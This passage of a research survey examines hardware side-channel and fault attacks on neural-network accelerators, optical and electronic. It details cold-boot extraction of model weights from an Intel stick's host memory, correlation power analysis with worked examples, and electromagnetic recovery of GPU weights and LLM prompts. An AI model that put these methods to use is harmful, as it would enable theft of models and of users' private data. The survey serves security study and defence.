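Shiomi, Kotsugi and colleagues (2021), in *Tamper-Resistant Optical Logic Circuits Based on Integrated Nanophotonics*, came closer to accelerator hardware with logic gates built from electronically controlled phase shifters. The gates represent a 0 or a 1 only by the phase of the light. If the two phases are half a wave apart, the amplitudes are +1 and −1 and both have a power of 1, so someone who measures only the power cannot tell a 0 from a 1. The electrical part of the circuit also leaks less, because the sudden changes in current that determine the strength of its radio signal are 300 times smaller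 than in a conventional logic gate.

An attack is still possible when the signal is 300 times weaker. Averaging n traces reduces random noise by a factor of √n, so with the same noise an attacker would need 300², or 90,000, times as many traces. A one-minute attack could then take two months, which would seriously hinder a thief who has the device but would not necessarily stop them.

Power does not stay constant in optical matrix multiplication. An accelerator's MZIs convert phase differences into power differences, because the detectors can read an answer only if the power depends on the weights and inputs. Even in optical logic, the data often arrives electrically. *Cryptographic Circuit Technology Consisting of Optical Logic Gates* (Takahashi, Chida and colleagues, 2022) describes an optical circuit from NTT for the standard cipher AES. The circuit looks up values in a table by steering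 light through a tree of MZI switches, and the eight input bits reach the switches as voltages.

Jun Shiomi later joined the Osaka group's work on fault attacks, and so has contributed to both sides of the argument. The two positions are compatible, because an attacker can still use heat to cause faults in a waveguide that confines its light. In *SecONN*, Nishida and colleagues accept that the logic designs of 2007 and 2021 work well against side channels, but point out that these designs do not protect against faults.

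### The easier route through the electronics

An attacker does not have to read the weights from the light. For example, the 0.75 in the top left corner of the earlier matrix first travels from storage to a phase shifter.

| Where the weight is | Its form | What an attacker would get |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent storage | A number in a file, perhaps encrypted | The exact weight, given the key |
| Main memory | A readable number | The exact weight |
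| Processor, after the matrix is factorised | Part of a list of angles | The weight, by multiplying the factors together |
| Input of the converter | Angles rounded to a few bits | An approximate weight |
| Wire to the phase shifter | A voltage | A rough weight, after calibration |
| Phase shifter | Heat and a delay in the light | A rough weight, after measuring the other phase shifters too |

In the first four rows of the table, the weight is digital, so a copy is as good as the original. Theft from storage is already a problem for ordinary phones. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues) lists theft among the new risks of keeping models on users' devices. Some designs store the angles instead of the weights, but a thief can use the angles just as well.

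Copies of the weights are less useful when taken closer to the optics. *SecONN* sets the weights with 4-bit signals in its simulations. If the 16 levels are spread evenly over a full turn, they are 22.5° apart, and the nearest level to the 60° in the earlier example is 67.5°. The MZI then passes 0.56 of the amplitude instead of 0.5. After the converter, as Göhring de Magalhães and colleagues describe, the controller's voltage drives a microheater on top of one arm of the MZI. A stolen voltage reveals little without that heater's calibration data. An attacker also can't recover the 0.75 from a single phase shifter, since every entry of the matrix depends on several.

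Large models increase traffic through the digital part of the route. Unless the device processes many inputs per round, the settings for all 128 rounds of the earlier layer pass through the electronics again for every input.

*DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) showed how easy the digital route can be. It targeted the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, an electronic accelerator that plugs into a host computer, here a Raspberry Pi. Intel's software can encrypt the model in storage, but the host has to decrypt it into memory before sending it to the stick.

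The team chilled the host's memory chip to about −30 °C with a can of compressed air, because cold memory keeps its contents for longer without power. They then replaced the memory card that holds the operating system with their own and restarted the computer. The start-up process did not clear the chip, so their program could copy its contents. Afterwards an attacker can put the original card back and leave the device working normally.

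To find the model in the memory dump, the team first located the description of the network's layers, a text file with recognisable opening and closing tags that shows how many weights to expect. They then looked for a run of that many numbers that mostly lay between −5 and 5 and did not also make sense as text. A few bits had flipped. If the leading exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 flips, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can ruin the whole network. The team halved any such number until it was back in range, which gives 4 in this example. That value is still wrong, but the network can usually tolerate it.

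They attacked six small image-recognition networks 100 times each and recovered the layer structure every time. The recovered weights had an error rate of 0.04%, and the copies lost at most 0.5% of the original accuracy. The copies also helped with other attacks. For one network, about 98% of the misleading images they designed on one model also worked on the other.

The team recovered 99.96% of the data at −30 °C, 99% at −20 °C and only 62% at −10 °C. Repeating the attack helped little because the errors tended to hit the same bits each time. At the higher error rates of earlier cold-boot attacks, the copied models lost up to 70% of their accuracy. The team restored most of the lost accuracy by training the copy to imitate the original's answers on similar images, which requires continued access to the working device.

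The equipment cost less than $10. Won and colleagues estimate that earlier attacks that stole weights cost $1,000 to $10,000 using power measurements, $10,000 to $100,000 using electromagnetic measurements, and over $100,000 using deliberately induced faults.

Intel recommended running the model in a secure enclave, a protected area of the processor, but cheap host computers do not always have one. Clearing the memory at start-up would also stop the basic attack, though a more skilled attacker could disable that step. Soldering the memory in place is not enough, because the Raspberry Pi attack never removed the memory. *Ice Ice Baby*, a 2023 REcon talk, also presented a robot that extracts the contents of non-removable memory chips in modern devices and costs less than $1,000 to build. Protections for the accelerator do not help either. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues,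 2025) presents a side-channel defence for Google's Edge TPU and leaves cold-boot attacks to separate defences.

The attack on the Intel stick does not touch the stick itself, so replacing it with an optical accelerator would make no difference if the host still decrypted the weights. Lee and colleagues make the same point about software, noting that an attacker who controls the host processor can potentially get the data without attacking the accelerator.

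If a thief always takes the cheapest route, then

cost of theft = min(storage, memory, converter, optics).

If attacking the memory costs $10, it hardly matters whether attacking the optics costs $500 or $500,000. This is a good argument that optics do not make theft easier today, but it does not show that an optical accelerator is safer than an electronic one, since both have the same storage and memory. The argument also no longer holds once a designer protects the memory. In the NEUROPULS design, the host never receives readable weights, so the cheapest attack would target the control chip, the converters or the optics, and the cost of attacking each would start to matter.

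The argument is also weaker for corruption than for theft. Checksums on stored weights do not detect an attacker heating a phase shifter, so the optics could be easier to sabotage than the memory, even where weights are easier to steal from memory.

### Guarded rooms

The remaining argument is that the concern is premature. Most of the attacks so far require the attacker to stand near the device, own it or open it, and optical machines today are mostly in laboratories and server rooms. Even Nishida and colleagues place optical edge computing "in the near future".

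This is a fair point about urgency, and an operator choosing what to protect this year should worry first about the memory of electronic edge devices. But it doesn't settle whether optical accelerators would be more exposed outside guarded sites, where several groups want to use them. NEUROPULS is designing for the edge, and Takahashi and colleagues describe NTT's plan to bring optical technology from the network into terminal devices.

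The problem is also worth studying early. Lee and colleagues note that many hardware vulnerabilities come from the inherent behaviour of circuits, so designers cannot simply remove them as they would a programming error. A company that discovers such a weakness after selling a million cameras cannot replace the chips with a software update.

Guarding a site does not prevent every physical measurement. When several customers share a reprogrammable chip in a data centre, one of them can load a circuit that senses the activity of another's accelerator. Lee and colleagues therefore consider the chip's own security relevant in the cloud as well as at the edge.

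### Four questions

The two sides disagree on four questions of fact:

1. Reach: who can get to an optical accelerator, and how close? The Osaka group expects attackers to have access at the edge, while sceptics point to the locked room.
2. Reading: can an attacker recover the weights or inputs from the optics or the circuits that drive them? NEUROPULS relies on the confinement of light but concedes a possible leak between the chips.
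3. Corruption: can an attacker with heat or a laser make the machine give a wrong answer, and is this easier than changing the digital weights?
4. Protection: which defences still work when a weight is a phase instead of a string of bits, and do optics make any new ones possible?

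## Who can get at an accelerator, and where optical ones are installed

A physical attack is a realistic threat only if someone with a motive can get close enough to the device for long enough. A passer-by may have minutes, a thief weeks and an owner years. For optical accelerators, it also matters whether anyone has installed one where these people can reach it.

### Attackers and their access

Oesch, Weber and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States sort attackers into four profiles in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026).

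- Input access: the attacker chooses inputs and sees the outputs, like someone who holds a photograph up to a door camera and watches whether the door opens.
- Software control: the attacker controls an application, a driver or the operating system.
- Device capture: the attacker holds the device and can read its storage, measure its power draw or radio emissions, and attempt some fault injection.
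- Laboratory access: the attacker can also remove the chip's package and probe the circuit.

Device capture corresponds to possession, and laboratory access corresponds to opening the device. None of the profiles quite fits a person who is only near the device, such as someone with an antenna on the other side of a wall. *PermuteV* (2025), a design for a processor that resists side-channel attacks, treats radio emissions as the main threat to small edge devices because an attacker can measure them without modifying the hardware. Many of these devices also run very simple software, which leaves an attacker little chance to install a spying program instead.

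The table below applies the three degrees of access to four kinds of device. The times are rough estimates.

| Device | Passer-by | Owner or operator | Thief | Technician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Proximity for minutes, on a train or in a café | Possession for years, and opening if they accept the risk of breaking it | Possession and opening for weeks, usually of a locked phone | Opening for an hour or a day during a repair |
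| Camera or vehicle | Proximity for hours, at night or in a car park | Possession and opening for years | Possession and opening for weeks, though the owner soon notices | Opening for a few hours at each service |
| Edge server in a shop or at a phone mast | Proximity during a shop's opening hours, but little at a fenced mast | Possession and opening for years; shop staff have proximity every day | Possession and opening for weeks, after a break-in that may set off an alarm | Opening for a few hours, often alone |
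| Rack on a customer's premises | None, if the door is locked | Possession and opening for years | Rare, because racks are heavy and usually behind locked doors | Opening for a few hours, perhaps with an escort |

People who can get at an accelerator want different things. A passer-by may want one wrong answer at one moment, such as a camera that misses an intruder. A thief may want the private data on a phone, the keys that unlock other devices, or just the phone's resale value. A dishonest technician could copy a customer's data, or attach a small recorder at one service visit and collect it at the next.

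A supplier can reach all four kinds of device before the customer does and open them unnoticed. Oesch and colleagues treat this as a separate scenario because it undermines the assumption that the device started out genuine. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels. Sellers of counterfeits presumably want money rather than weights, but a counterfeit may lack the protections of the chip it imitates.

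### What time and distance are worth

Oesch and colleagues argue that a meaningful security claim has to state how many queries or traces, how much time and equipment, and how many captured devices the attacker is assumed to have. This matters because a passer-by and an owner have different resources.

Suppose a camera runs its network ten times a second and an attacker records one trace each time. A passer-by who stays for five minutes gets 3,000 traces. An owner who records for a year gets about 315 million. Since noise falls with the square root of the number of traces, an owner with the same equipment at the same distance can detect a signal that is weaker by a factor of

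√(315,000,000 / 3,000) ≈ 324.

That would be enough to offset the 300-fold reduction in the electrical signal of the 2021 optical logic gates, so a defence that stops a passer-by may only delay an attacker who owns the device.

Distance is an even bigger handicap for the passer-by. The magnetic field near a small loop of current weakens with the cube of the distance. Moving a coil from 1 centimetre to 10 centimetres away makes the signal 1,000 times weaker, so the attacker needs a million times as many traces to get the same result. An attack that takes five minutes at 1 centimetre would take about nine and a half years at 10 centimetres. The passer-by could hide a recorder near the camera to remove the time limit, but distance would still weaken the signal.

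The calculation assumes that only the chip emits the signal, but long wires on a circuit board can act as antennas and carry some of it farther. Even so, someone who wants to recover a whole model would do much better to get hold of a device.

### The owner as attacker

Ordinary device security protects the owner. A phone's lock screen and encrypted storage are meant to stop thieves, and the owner can get past both by typing a code. But the owner usually doesn't own the models inside the phone's apps. To the company that trained such a model, the owner is a possible thief who has the device legally, knows the code and has plenty of time.

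Kurian and colleagues assume an attacker on Google's Edge TPU who could easily be the device's owner. The attacker has the device while it runs, chooses its inputs and records its power draw or radio emissions. They know the network's general design, such as the number and size of its layers, but not its weights, the chip's internal structure or its instruction set. The defender is the model's developer, who controls the training and loads the model onto the device, so Kurian and colleagues build their defence into the training, before the device is deployed.

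The owner of a device may attack it to remove a restriction or to copy a model without paying. People who used voltage glitches to modify the Nintendo Switch were typically working on consoles they had bought. An owner may also want the device to give wrong results. A haulage company might prefer that the drowsiness cameras in its lorries raise fewer alarms, especially if an insurer sees the alarms.

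Security that relies on the user noticing something strange also fails when the attacker is the owner. A user may notice that a camera is missing or that someone has opened a vehicle's dashboard. But if the owner opens the device, no one else will know unless the device detects the opening and can report it to them.

### Racks on a customer's premises

An accelerator on a customer's premises belongs to an organisation with locked doors and its own technicians. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) explains that in the cloud, separate companies own and vouch for the hardware, the platform and the weights. A customer running the system on its own site operates more of it and has to make checks that a cloud provider used to make. The model's publisher also has a problem, because its weights are on a machine that belongs to someone else.

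Microsoft distinguishes between theft at rest, which targets stored files and keys, and theft at runtime, when a compromised process holds the decrypted weights. It recommends releasing weights, keys or data to a machine only after checking whether the machine and its software are in an approved state and where the model and its other components came from. The machine can show its state by attestation, a cryptographic proof of what it is running. Both checks are necessary because a trustworthy machine can load a poisoned model, and knowing that a model is genuine doesn't reveal whether the machine running it is compromised.

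Ordinary application security largely misses an accelerator's drivers and its direct access to memory. If the protected area of the machine doesn't extend to the accelerator, a host with enough privileges may be able to read or change the weights on their way to it. This applies equally to optical and electronic accelerators, and the host of an optical one also has to handle its calibration data.

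Because a machine can change after it passes the check, Microsoft suggests treating the release as a lease that expires when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. This is harder at a disconnected site, such as a ship or a mine, where the machine can't rely on the cloud for live detection, policy updates or revocation. It has to enforce the rules locally and postpone risky operations it can't verify. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that working offline can also delay software patches and oversight. Oesch and colleagues point out that revocation can cut a device off from new updates and keys but can't recall weights that someone has already extracted.

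Microsoft writes mainly for customers who want to defend their sites. It mentions publishers who want to protect their models, but says less about what they should do if the customer is the thief. It advises using physical controls to cover whatever measurement can't detect. On a customer's premises, however, the locks, alarms and guards usually belong to the customer, so they protect the publisher less against the customer than against outsiders. A publisher who distrusts the customer has to depend on protections inside the hardware.

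### From one device to many

The table understates the risk to mass-produced devices, because an attacker doesn't have to study the device they want to attack. Microsoft's *Securing the intelligent edge* gives the example of a hacker who buys a controller similar to those in public buildings, analyses it at home and uses what they learn against the installed ones. Similarly, someone who has only a few minutes near a camera on a garden wall can spend a year studying another camera of the same model.

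Oesch and colleagues write that if all the devices in a fleet run the same network, extracting it from one compromises them all. The attacker can use the copy to design a misleading image and show it to any camera in the fleet. Such images often also fool other networks trained for the same task. With the firmware and communication protocols from the captured device, an attacker might reach the remaining devices and degrade their models so that they fail only under particular conditions.

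Attackers can also reach many devices without capturing any. Oesch and colleagues cite Verkada, a security-camera company that lacked basic measures such as strong passwords and proper network controls. In 2021, hackers gained access to 150,000 of its customers' live cameras. For a company with security this weak, physical attacks with a coil or a laser are a less urgent threat than remote ones.

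Every optical accelerator of the same model holds the same digital weights, so a thief can steal them from whichever unit is easiest to get. But each optical chip needs its own calibration, so an attacker who has worked out which disturbance produces a specific wrong answer on one chip may have to work it out again on the next. The attacker also needs an optical accelerator to practise on, which is much harder to obtain than a camera.

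### The three companies in the forecast

In their 2024 paper, Nishida and colleagues based their forecast about the edge on commercial releases by three companies, Lightmatter, Luminous and LightOn. The inference is weak even if the releases happened, because a commercial release doesn't show where a product will be installed. Companies sell MRI scanners, for example, but hardly any are in private homes.

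The paper cites a source only for Lightmatter's release, and that source is a 2020 conference talk about a processor called Mars. Lightmatter has since built the six-chip processor described earlier, which runs well-known image and language networks without modification. But in a foreword from April 2025, the company introduced it as research and "a look-ahead at what may come tomorrow". It also said that the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips, and committed itself to that work.

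An optical interconnect carries data between conventional chips and doesn't do the multiplication. An attacker who heated one might disrupt the data, but no weights are set in its phase shifters. *Remember optical computing?*, by trade analyst Peddie, counts roughly six companies working on optical computing and ten or more on optical interconnects, with Lightmatter in both groups. Peddie calls Lightmatter's processor pre-commercial. News that a company has sold "photonic AI chips" may therefore refer to hardware that doesn't compute with light.

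The processor would also be a poor fit for a phone. It uses 78 watts of electrical power, so a 15-watt-hour phone battery would run it for less than 12 minutes. Lightmatter shows it on a card in a server that holds up to eight of the processors, with eight servers in a rack. The 64 processors in a full rack would use about 5 kilowatts, not counting the ordinary processors that control them.

The evidence about Luminous is thinner. Tech Brew's *A new startup thinks light is the key* (2022) reported that the company had raised $105 million to build the world's most powerful supercomputer. A year later, Jander (2023), in *Profile*, described the company as focused on AI-equipped edge devices. These are very different products, and it is unclear whether Luminous delivered either. Nishida and colleagues cite no source for LightOn's release, so it adds little support to the forecast unless someone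 can show where LightOn's hardware is in use.

### Q.ANT's servers

Q.ANT, a Stuttgart company that the laser manufacturer Trumpf founded in 2018, has the best record of actual use. Its optical processor is a card that plugs into a standard server. In July 2025, Optics and Photonics News' *German Supercomputing Center Deploys World's First Photonic AI Processor* reported that the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Garching, near Munich, had switched on one of these servers. The article quotes the centre's chairman, Dieter Kranzlmüller, on the deployment, so the company isn't the only source for it.

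It is less certain how Garching uses the server. Q.ANT's chief executive said in the same article that the processors were "being evaluated" under practical workloads. Q.ANT now describes the machines at Garching and at a second supercomputing centre, in Jülich, as operational co-processors, but it offers the server to other customers only for evaluation, in selected data centres. "In use" at Garching and Jülich therefore seems to mean that researchers run real work on the machines to evaluate them.

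Peddie writes that two more computing centres were due to receive installations in early 2026, and that the production line could support 100 to 500 server deployments a year. He also says demand exceeds production. This is good evidence that customers want the machines, but he names only two sites where processors are already running, Garching and Jülich.

The newest processor, Gen 2+, appeared at a supercomputing conference in Chicago in November 2026. According to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*, a company press release, it can perform a discrete Fourier transform in one optical operation. The transform takes N numbers x₀, x₁, … and works out how strongly each frequency is present in them:

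Xₖ = Σ xₙ e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n from 0 to N − 1.

Q.ANT used this in place of an attention layer in a language model, while an AMD graphics processor did other parts of the work. The exponentials in the formula are the same for every user and every model, so the optical component contains no learned weights for a thief to read, but someone who disturbed it could still corrupt the answer.

Q.ANT plans to sell systems that combine Gen 2 and Gen 2+ processors in the second half of 2027. *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light* (Peddie, 2026) gives the same date. Until then, according to the press release, developers can use real hardware through a pilot with the German cloud company IONOS or simulate it on an ordinary computer. Pilot users can send inputs and read outputs, but they have no physical access to the machine.

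Q.ANT specifies a server that fills four slots of a standard rack and operates at 15 to 35 °C, which doesn't suggest that its hardware will soon move into phones or roadside cabinets. An unheated outdoor cabinet in Stuttgart would be colder than that on most winter nights. The company rates the processor at 150 watts, although Peddie reports about 30.

The speed is also low so far. The specification lists 8 billion operations a second, about 8,000 times fewer than Lightmatter reports for its research processor, while the electronic accelerator in a recent phone performs trillions. The comparison is rough because these operations differ in precision, but it casts doubt on one of Peddie's figures, a roughly 50-fold advantage over conventional electronics in matrix-vector multiplication. An update to the same article gives a 50-fold improvement over Q.ANT's first generation, which is more plausible.

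### Lumai's servers and an order for the front line

Lumai, a company in Oxford, builds servers that represent numbers by the intensity of light. The light travels through open space between lenses rather than in waveguides, so the earlier argument that light stays within a micrometre of its waveguide doesn't apply. An attacker would still have to open the server to reach the beams.

In November 2026, the UK research funding agency ARIA chose Lumai's Iris servers for its Scaling Inference Lab, which tests new AI hardware in a commercial data centre. Photonics Online's press release *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology* says in its text that ARIA "will deploy" the servers, although its headline uses the present tense. David Lewis, ARIA's chief science and technology officer, calls Lumai's technology the most mature optical platform the agency evaluated.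 His assessment is useful outside support for the hardware, but not for Lumai's claim that it could cut a data centre's power consumption by 90%, which the deployment is supposed to help test.

The Iris servers are meant for prefill, the stage in which a language model processes the whole prompt before producing the first word. Conventional chips would then generate the answer. This split suits a data centre with many users better than a camera or a phone.

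The closest example to an edge installation is an order for five NeuraWave machines from Quantum Computing Inc. (QCi), an American photonics company. Photonics Online's *Quantum Computing Inc. Announces Framework Agreement With Planck Dynamics* (2026), a June press release, reports that the customer is a Dutch defence company that builds AI systems for soldiers in vehicles, special forces and border protection. QCi expected to deliver the machines during 2026. The agreement could grow to 100 machines and more than $10 million, or about $100,000 each, if the customer reaches certain milestones.

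NeuraWave is a reservoir computer, which passes its input through a fixed physical system and trains only the final step. If u(t) is the input at time t and s(t) is the state of the system, then

s(t) = f(A s(t−1) + B u(t)), and the output is y(t) = W s(t).

The hardware fixes A, B and the nonlinear function f, and training changes only W. In many optical versions, optical components compute the first equation and electronics apply W. In those machines, the learned weights would be in ordinary memory, so a thief would have no reason to measure the light to find them.

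A battlefield would also be an unusually hard place to protect an accelerator. An army that captured a vehicle could keep the machine indefinitely, open it in a government laboratory, and perhaps capture several more, without the limits that a passer-by or an ordinary thief faces. But in June the two companies had not yet agreed on development milestones and deployment schedules, and there is no confirmation that QCi has delivered the five machines.

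### How many are at the edge

| Company | Announced | Shipped | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | A research processor, April 2025 | Not as a commercial product | Its own research |
| Luminous | Plans for a supercomputer, March 2022 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Q.ANT | Gen 2+, with combined systems due in the second half of 2027 | Servers to Garching and Jülich | Under evaluation at Garching, as the centre confirms; at Jülich and through IONOS, according to the company |
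| Lumai | Servers for ARIA's laboratory, November 2026 | No confirmed delivery to ARIA | Not confirmed at ARIA |
| QCi | Order for five NeuraWave machines, June 2026 | No confirmed delivery | Not confirmed |

None of these five companies has a confirmed edge installation, though QCi's order could change that within months. Smaller companies and military programmes may have unannounced optical accelerators in the field.

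Fraunhofer HHI's *Photonic AI Chips Launch to the International Space Station* describes a NASA experiment that is exposing photonic AI chips to radiation, atomic oxygen and extreme temperature changes for several months, with results due in 2027. The experiment tests durability and does not use the chips as a working edge computer, but if they survive, that would weaken the objection that optical accelerators are too delicate to leave an air-conditioned room.

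For now, the people with physical access to the optical accelerators at Garching are mostly the centre's staff, service technicians and the supplier, Q.ANT. Q.ANT's chief executive told Peddie that the company makes its own wafers, packages the chips and builds the servers, which gives outside suppliers fewer chances to tamper with the hardware. Peddie also reports that the weights, inputs and outputs are in ordinary memory on the host computer, where a dishonest employee might copy them without knowing anything about optics.

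## What attackers have read from electronic accelerators

Since about 2018, researchers have used the power draw and radio emissions of electronic chips to recover neural network designs, private inputs and some weights. These results are the baseline for judging whether optical hardware leaks more or less. There is no comparable record for optical accelerators. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, point out that companies are bringing photonic processors to market before anyone fully understands their side channels.

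### Guessing a weight

Most attacks on weights use correlation power analysis (CPA), a method from cryptography. The attacker predicts how the chip's power draw would vary for each possible value of a weight, then keeps the value whose prediction best fits the measured traces.

To predict a chip's power draw, the attacker needs a rule that links it to the numbers the chip handles. A common rule is that the chip draws more power when the binary number contains more 1s. Suppose the input is 3 and the weight is either 5 or 7. A weight of 5 gives 15, which is 1111 in binary, with four 1s. A weight of 7 gives 21, which is 10101, with three. If the rule holds, the chip draws slightly more power with the weight of 5, so the attacker can tell the two weights apart.

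The attacker needs power readings for many different inputs, because they don't know how much power each 1 adds and other activity on the chip adds noise. In this made-up example, the true weight is 5 and the readings are in arbitrary units.

| Input | Power reading | 1s if the weight is 5 | 1s if the weight is 7 | 1s if the weight is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
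| 5 | 3.2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 4.1 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Correlation with the readings | | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.99 |

If h stands for the predicted counts, t for the readings, and h̄ and t̄ for their averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(h − h̄)(t − t̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(t − t̄)²).

The correlation coefficient is 1 when the readings rise and fall exactly in step with the predictions, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The units cancel out, so the attacker doesn't need to know how much power a bit set to 1 uses.

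A weight of 10 fits the readings as well as 5. Doubling a binary number only adds a 0 at the end, so the two weights give the same count of 1s for every positive input, and more traces would not distinguish them. The attacker can instead look at a later step, when the accelerator adds each product to a running total. If the input is 3 and the next product is 1, a weight of 5 makes the total 16 (10000, a single 1) and a weight of 10 makes it 31 (11111, five 1s). Doubling the next weight too would make the counts match again, but negative numbers usually prevent this because computers store them differently.

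Many attackers count the bits that change when a new total replaces the old one, which often predicts power consumption better. For example, going from 15 (01111) to 16 (10000) changes five bits.

CPA is efficient because the attacker can recover the weights one at a time. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, so nine weights take 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses. Guessing all nine together would take 256⁹, or about 5 × 10²¹. But the attacker uses each recovered weight in the prediction for the next, so one mistake can lead to others.

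### Finding the design first

The attacker also has to know the inputs and the network's design. *Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (Horvath, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 physical attacks on neural networks. Every method for extracting weights either assumed the design was known or recovered it first.

Recovering a network's design is often the easier part, because different types of layer leave different patterns in a trace. On a slow processor, an attacker can sometimes count the layers by eye. This often fails on highly parallel chips, so attackers also assume that the developer chose a common design, and they are usually right.

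The same review tested one of these assumptions on a commercial accelerator. Image-recognition networks slide small grids of weights across a picture, and attackers generally assume the grids are square. A 1 × 4 grid and a 2 × 2 grid both hold four weights, and their traces looked very similar except for a slight difference in timing. An attacker who mistook the 1 × 4 grid for a square one would start CPA with the wrong design and could end up with a useless copy.

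### Many multiplications at once

A simple processor does one multiplication at a time, so each appears separately in a power trace. An accelerator does many at once, and a measurement at the power supply shows only their combined power use.

Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, tested how many multipliers can run in parallel before correlation power analysis fails to recover their weights. They used a reprogrammable chip with an adjustable number of multipliers, each applying its own weight to the same input. With a single multiplier, about 20,000 power traces were enough to identify the correct pair of weights. With about eight running in parallel, some wrong guesses fitted the power readings better than any correct one, even with 100,000 traces. In simulations without noise, the limit was about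 15 multipliers.

Collecting more traces is unlikely to solve this. Averaging them reduces random noise, but the interference remains because the multipliers all receive the same input and their power draws vary together.

Commercial accelerators usually have far more than 15 multipliers. To read their weights, an attacker generally has to hold a small radio probe over one part of the chip, which often means opening the device. An attacker who only connects an instrument to the power cable may learn the neural network's design but is unlikely to get its weights.

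### From microcontrollers to edge GPUs

The best-known early attack targeted two microcontrollers, the small general-purpose chips in appliances and sensors, rather than an accelerator. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues described it in *CSI Neural Network* (2018), which appeared at a security conference in 2019. The attacker only observed the chips and knew some of the inputs. The attacker identified the nonlinear functions between layers by how long they took to run, and used the traces to find the number of layers and neurons. CPA then recovered the weights to a precision of about 0.01. Once the attacker knew the network, a single measurement was enough to recover an input.

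*BlackJack* (2023), which repeated the attack to test a defence, reports an accuracy loss of less than 1% for the networks stolen in the original attack. The theft was complete, but the conditions were easy because a microcontroller multiplies one pair of numbers at a time and can only run a small network.

Recovering a weight exactly takes more work even there. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of one weight on a microcontroller, with a 99% success rate from 171 traces. They had first recorded 50,000 traces with known weights on the same board, an advantage a real thief would not have. Of the network's 67 weights, they chose the easiest to recover, which the chip multiplies first and by a number the attacker picks.

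In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) attacked two real edge accelerators, Nvidia's Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, which are small computers for products such as cameras and drones. Each contains a GPU, a chip with many arithmetic units that work in parallel. The attacker, who already knows the network's design, opens the device and places a radio probe near the chip. The attacker also practices on a second device of the same model to find out where and when each weight leaks.

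Recording the traces took ten days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the newer Orin Nano, and lining them up took another day or two. Recovering each weight then took five or six minutes of computing. At six minutes each, the 864 weights in the first layer of the target network would take one machine three and a half days. A network with 550,000 weights, which is small by current standards, would take more than six years, or about 23 days on a hundred machines.

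This shows that weights leak from an edge GPU, but not that an attacker can copy a whole product. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the BarraCUDA team attacked an untrained network with random weights. Mistakes could not spread because the team recovered each weight using the true values of the earlier ones, which a thief would not have.

Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow guidelines to prevent physical access, which doesn't help when the attacker owns the device.

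### Kraken, up close and from a metre away

Newer GPUs do most of their neural-network arithmetic in Tensor Cores, units built to multiply matrices. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes the first attack on weights in these units. On an Orin Nano, the attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, using about 100,000 traces on average, whereas BarraCUDA had needed millions.

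Most of the improvement came from better predictions of power use. A GPU runs its calculations in groups, and within a group it multiplies the same weight by several inputs at once. Earlier attackers predicted the power of one of these multiplications and treated the rest as noise, while Horvath and colleagues predicted their combined power. They also combined readings from different moments in the same run, because the network reuses each weight as it moves across a picture. For one weight, combining three such moments cut the number of traces needed to about 10,000. Parallel hardware is therefore less of an obstacle when the attacker knows exactly how the chip divides up the work.

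The attack also depended on choosing the inputs. Each result in the Tensor Core mixed four 8-bit weights, which have about 4.3 billion possible combinations. The team set three of the four inputs to zero so that only one weight affected the result, leaving 256 values to test. An attacker can do this in the first layer, where the inputs come from outside, but not easily in deeper layers, where they come from the network.

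The far-field test used a different machine, a desktop computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. The team collected 2 million traces through glass with an antenna 100 centimetres away. They assumed the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights and was looking for the eighth, which left 5,106 candidates. The true weight ranked first, fifth and twelfth in the three weight matrices they tested.

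This is good evidence that information about weights reaches an antenna a metre away. The attacker started with seven of the eight weights, so the experiment was not a theft, and the team says that exploiting the leak is not yet practical. But someone at that distance can already learn simpler things. The traces plainly showed how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model generated, and earlier researchers had recovered the designs of image-recognition networks from a distance.

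The result also corrects the earlier estimate for a passer-by, which assumed that the signal weakens with the cube of the distance. That holds only very close to the source. At the frequencies of a fast GPU, radio waves dominate beyond a few centimetres, and their strength is inversely proportional to distance. Moving from 25 centimetres to 100 therefore makes the signal four times weaker and requires 16 times as many traces, compared with 4,096 times as many under the cube rule.

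An attacker may not need every weight of a language model. Developers often adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, a technique called LoRA, and an attacker who recognises the public model needs only the additional weights. But a language model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers before the first multiplication, so the attacker can't set three inputs out of four to zero.

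### Words and prompts from a language model

Some attackers want a user's prompts and the model's replies rather than the model itself. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, October 2026) describes an attempt to recover both. The researchers ran Llama 3.2 1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and held a radio probe against the underside of its circuit board. The model ran on the computer's ordinary processor, without an accelerator.

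A language model writes one token at a time. Its last step for each token is a matrix multiplication of the kind described earlier,

z = Wh.

Here h, the hidden state, is a list of 2,048 numbers that summarises the text so far. W has 128,256 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the model is more likely to output tokens with higher scores in z. Unlike in the attacks on weights, anyone can download the weights in W, and the secret is h.

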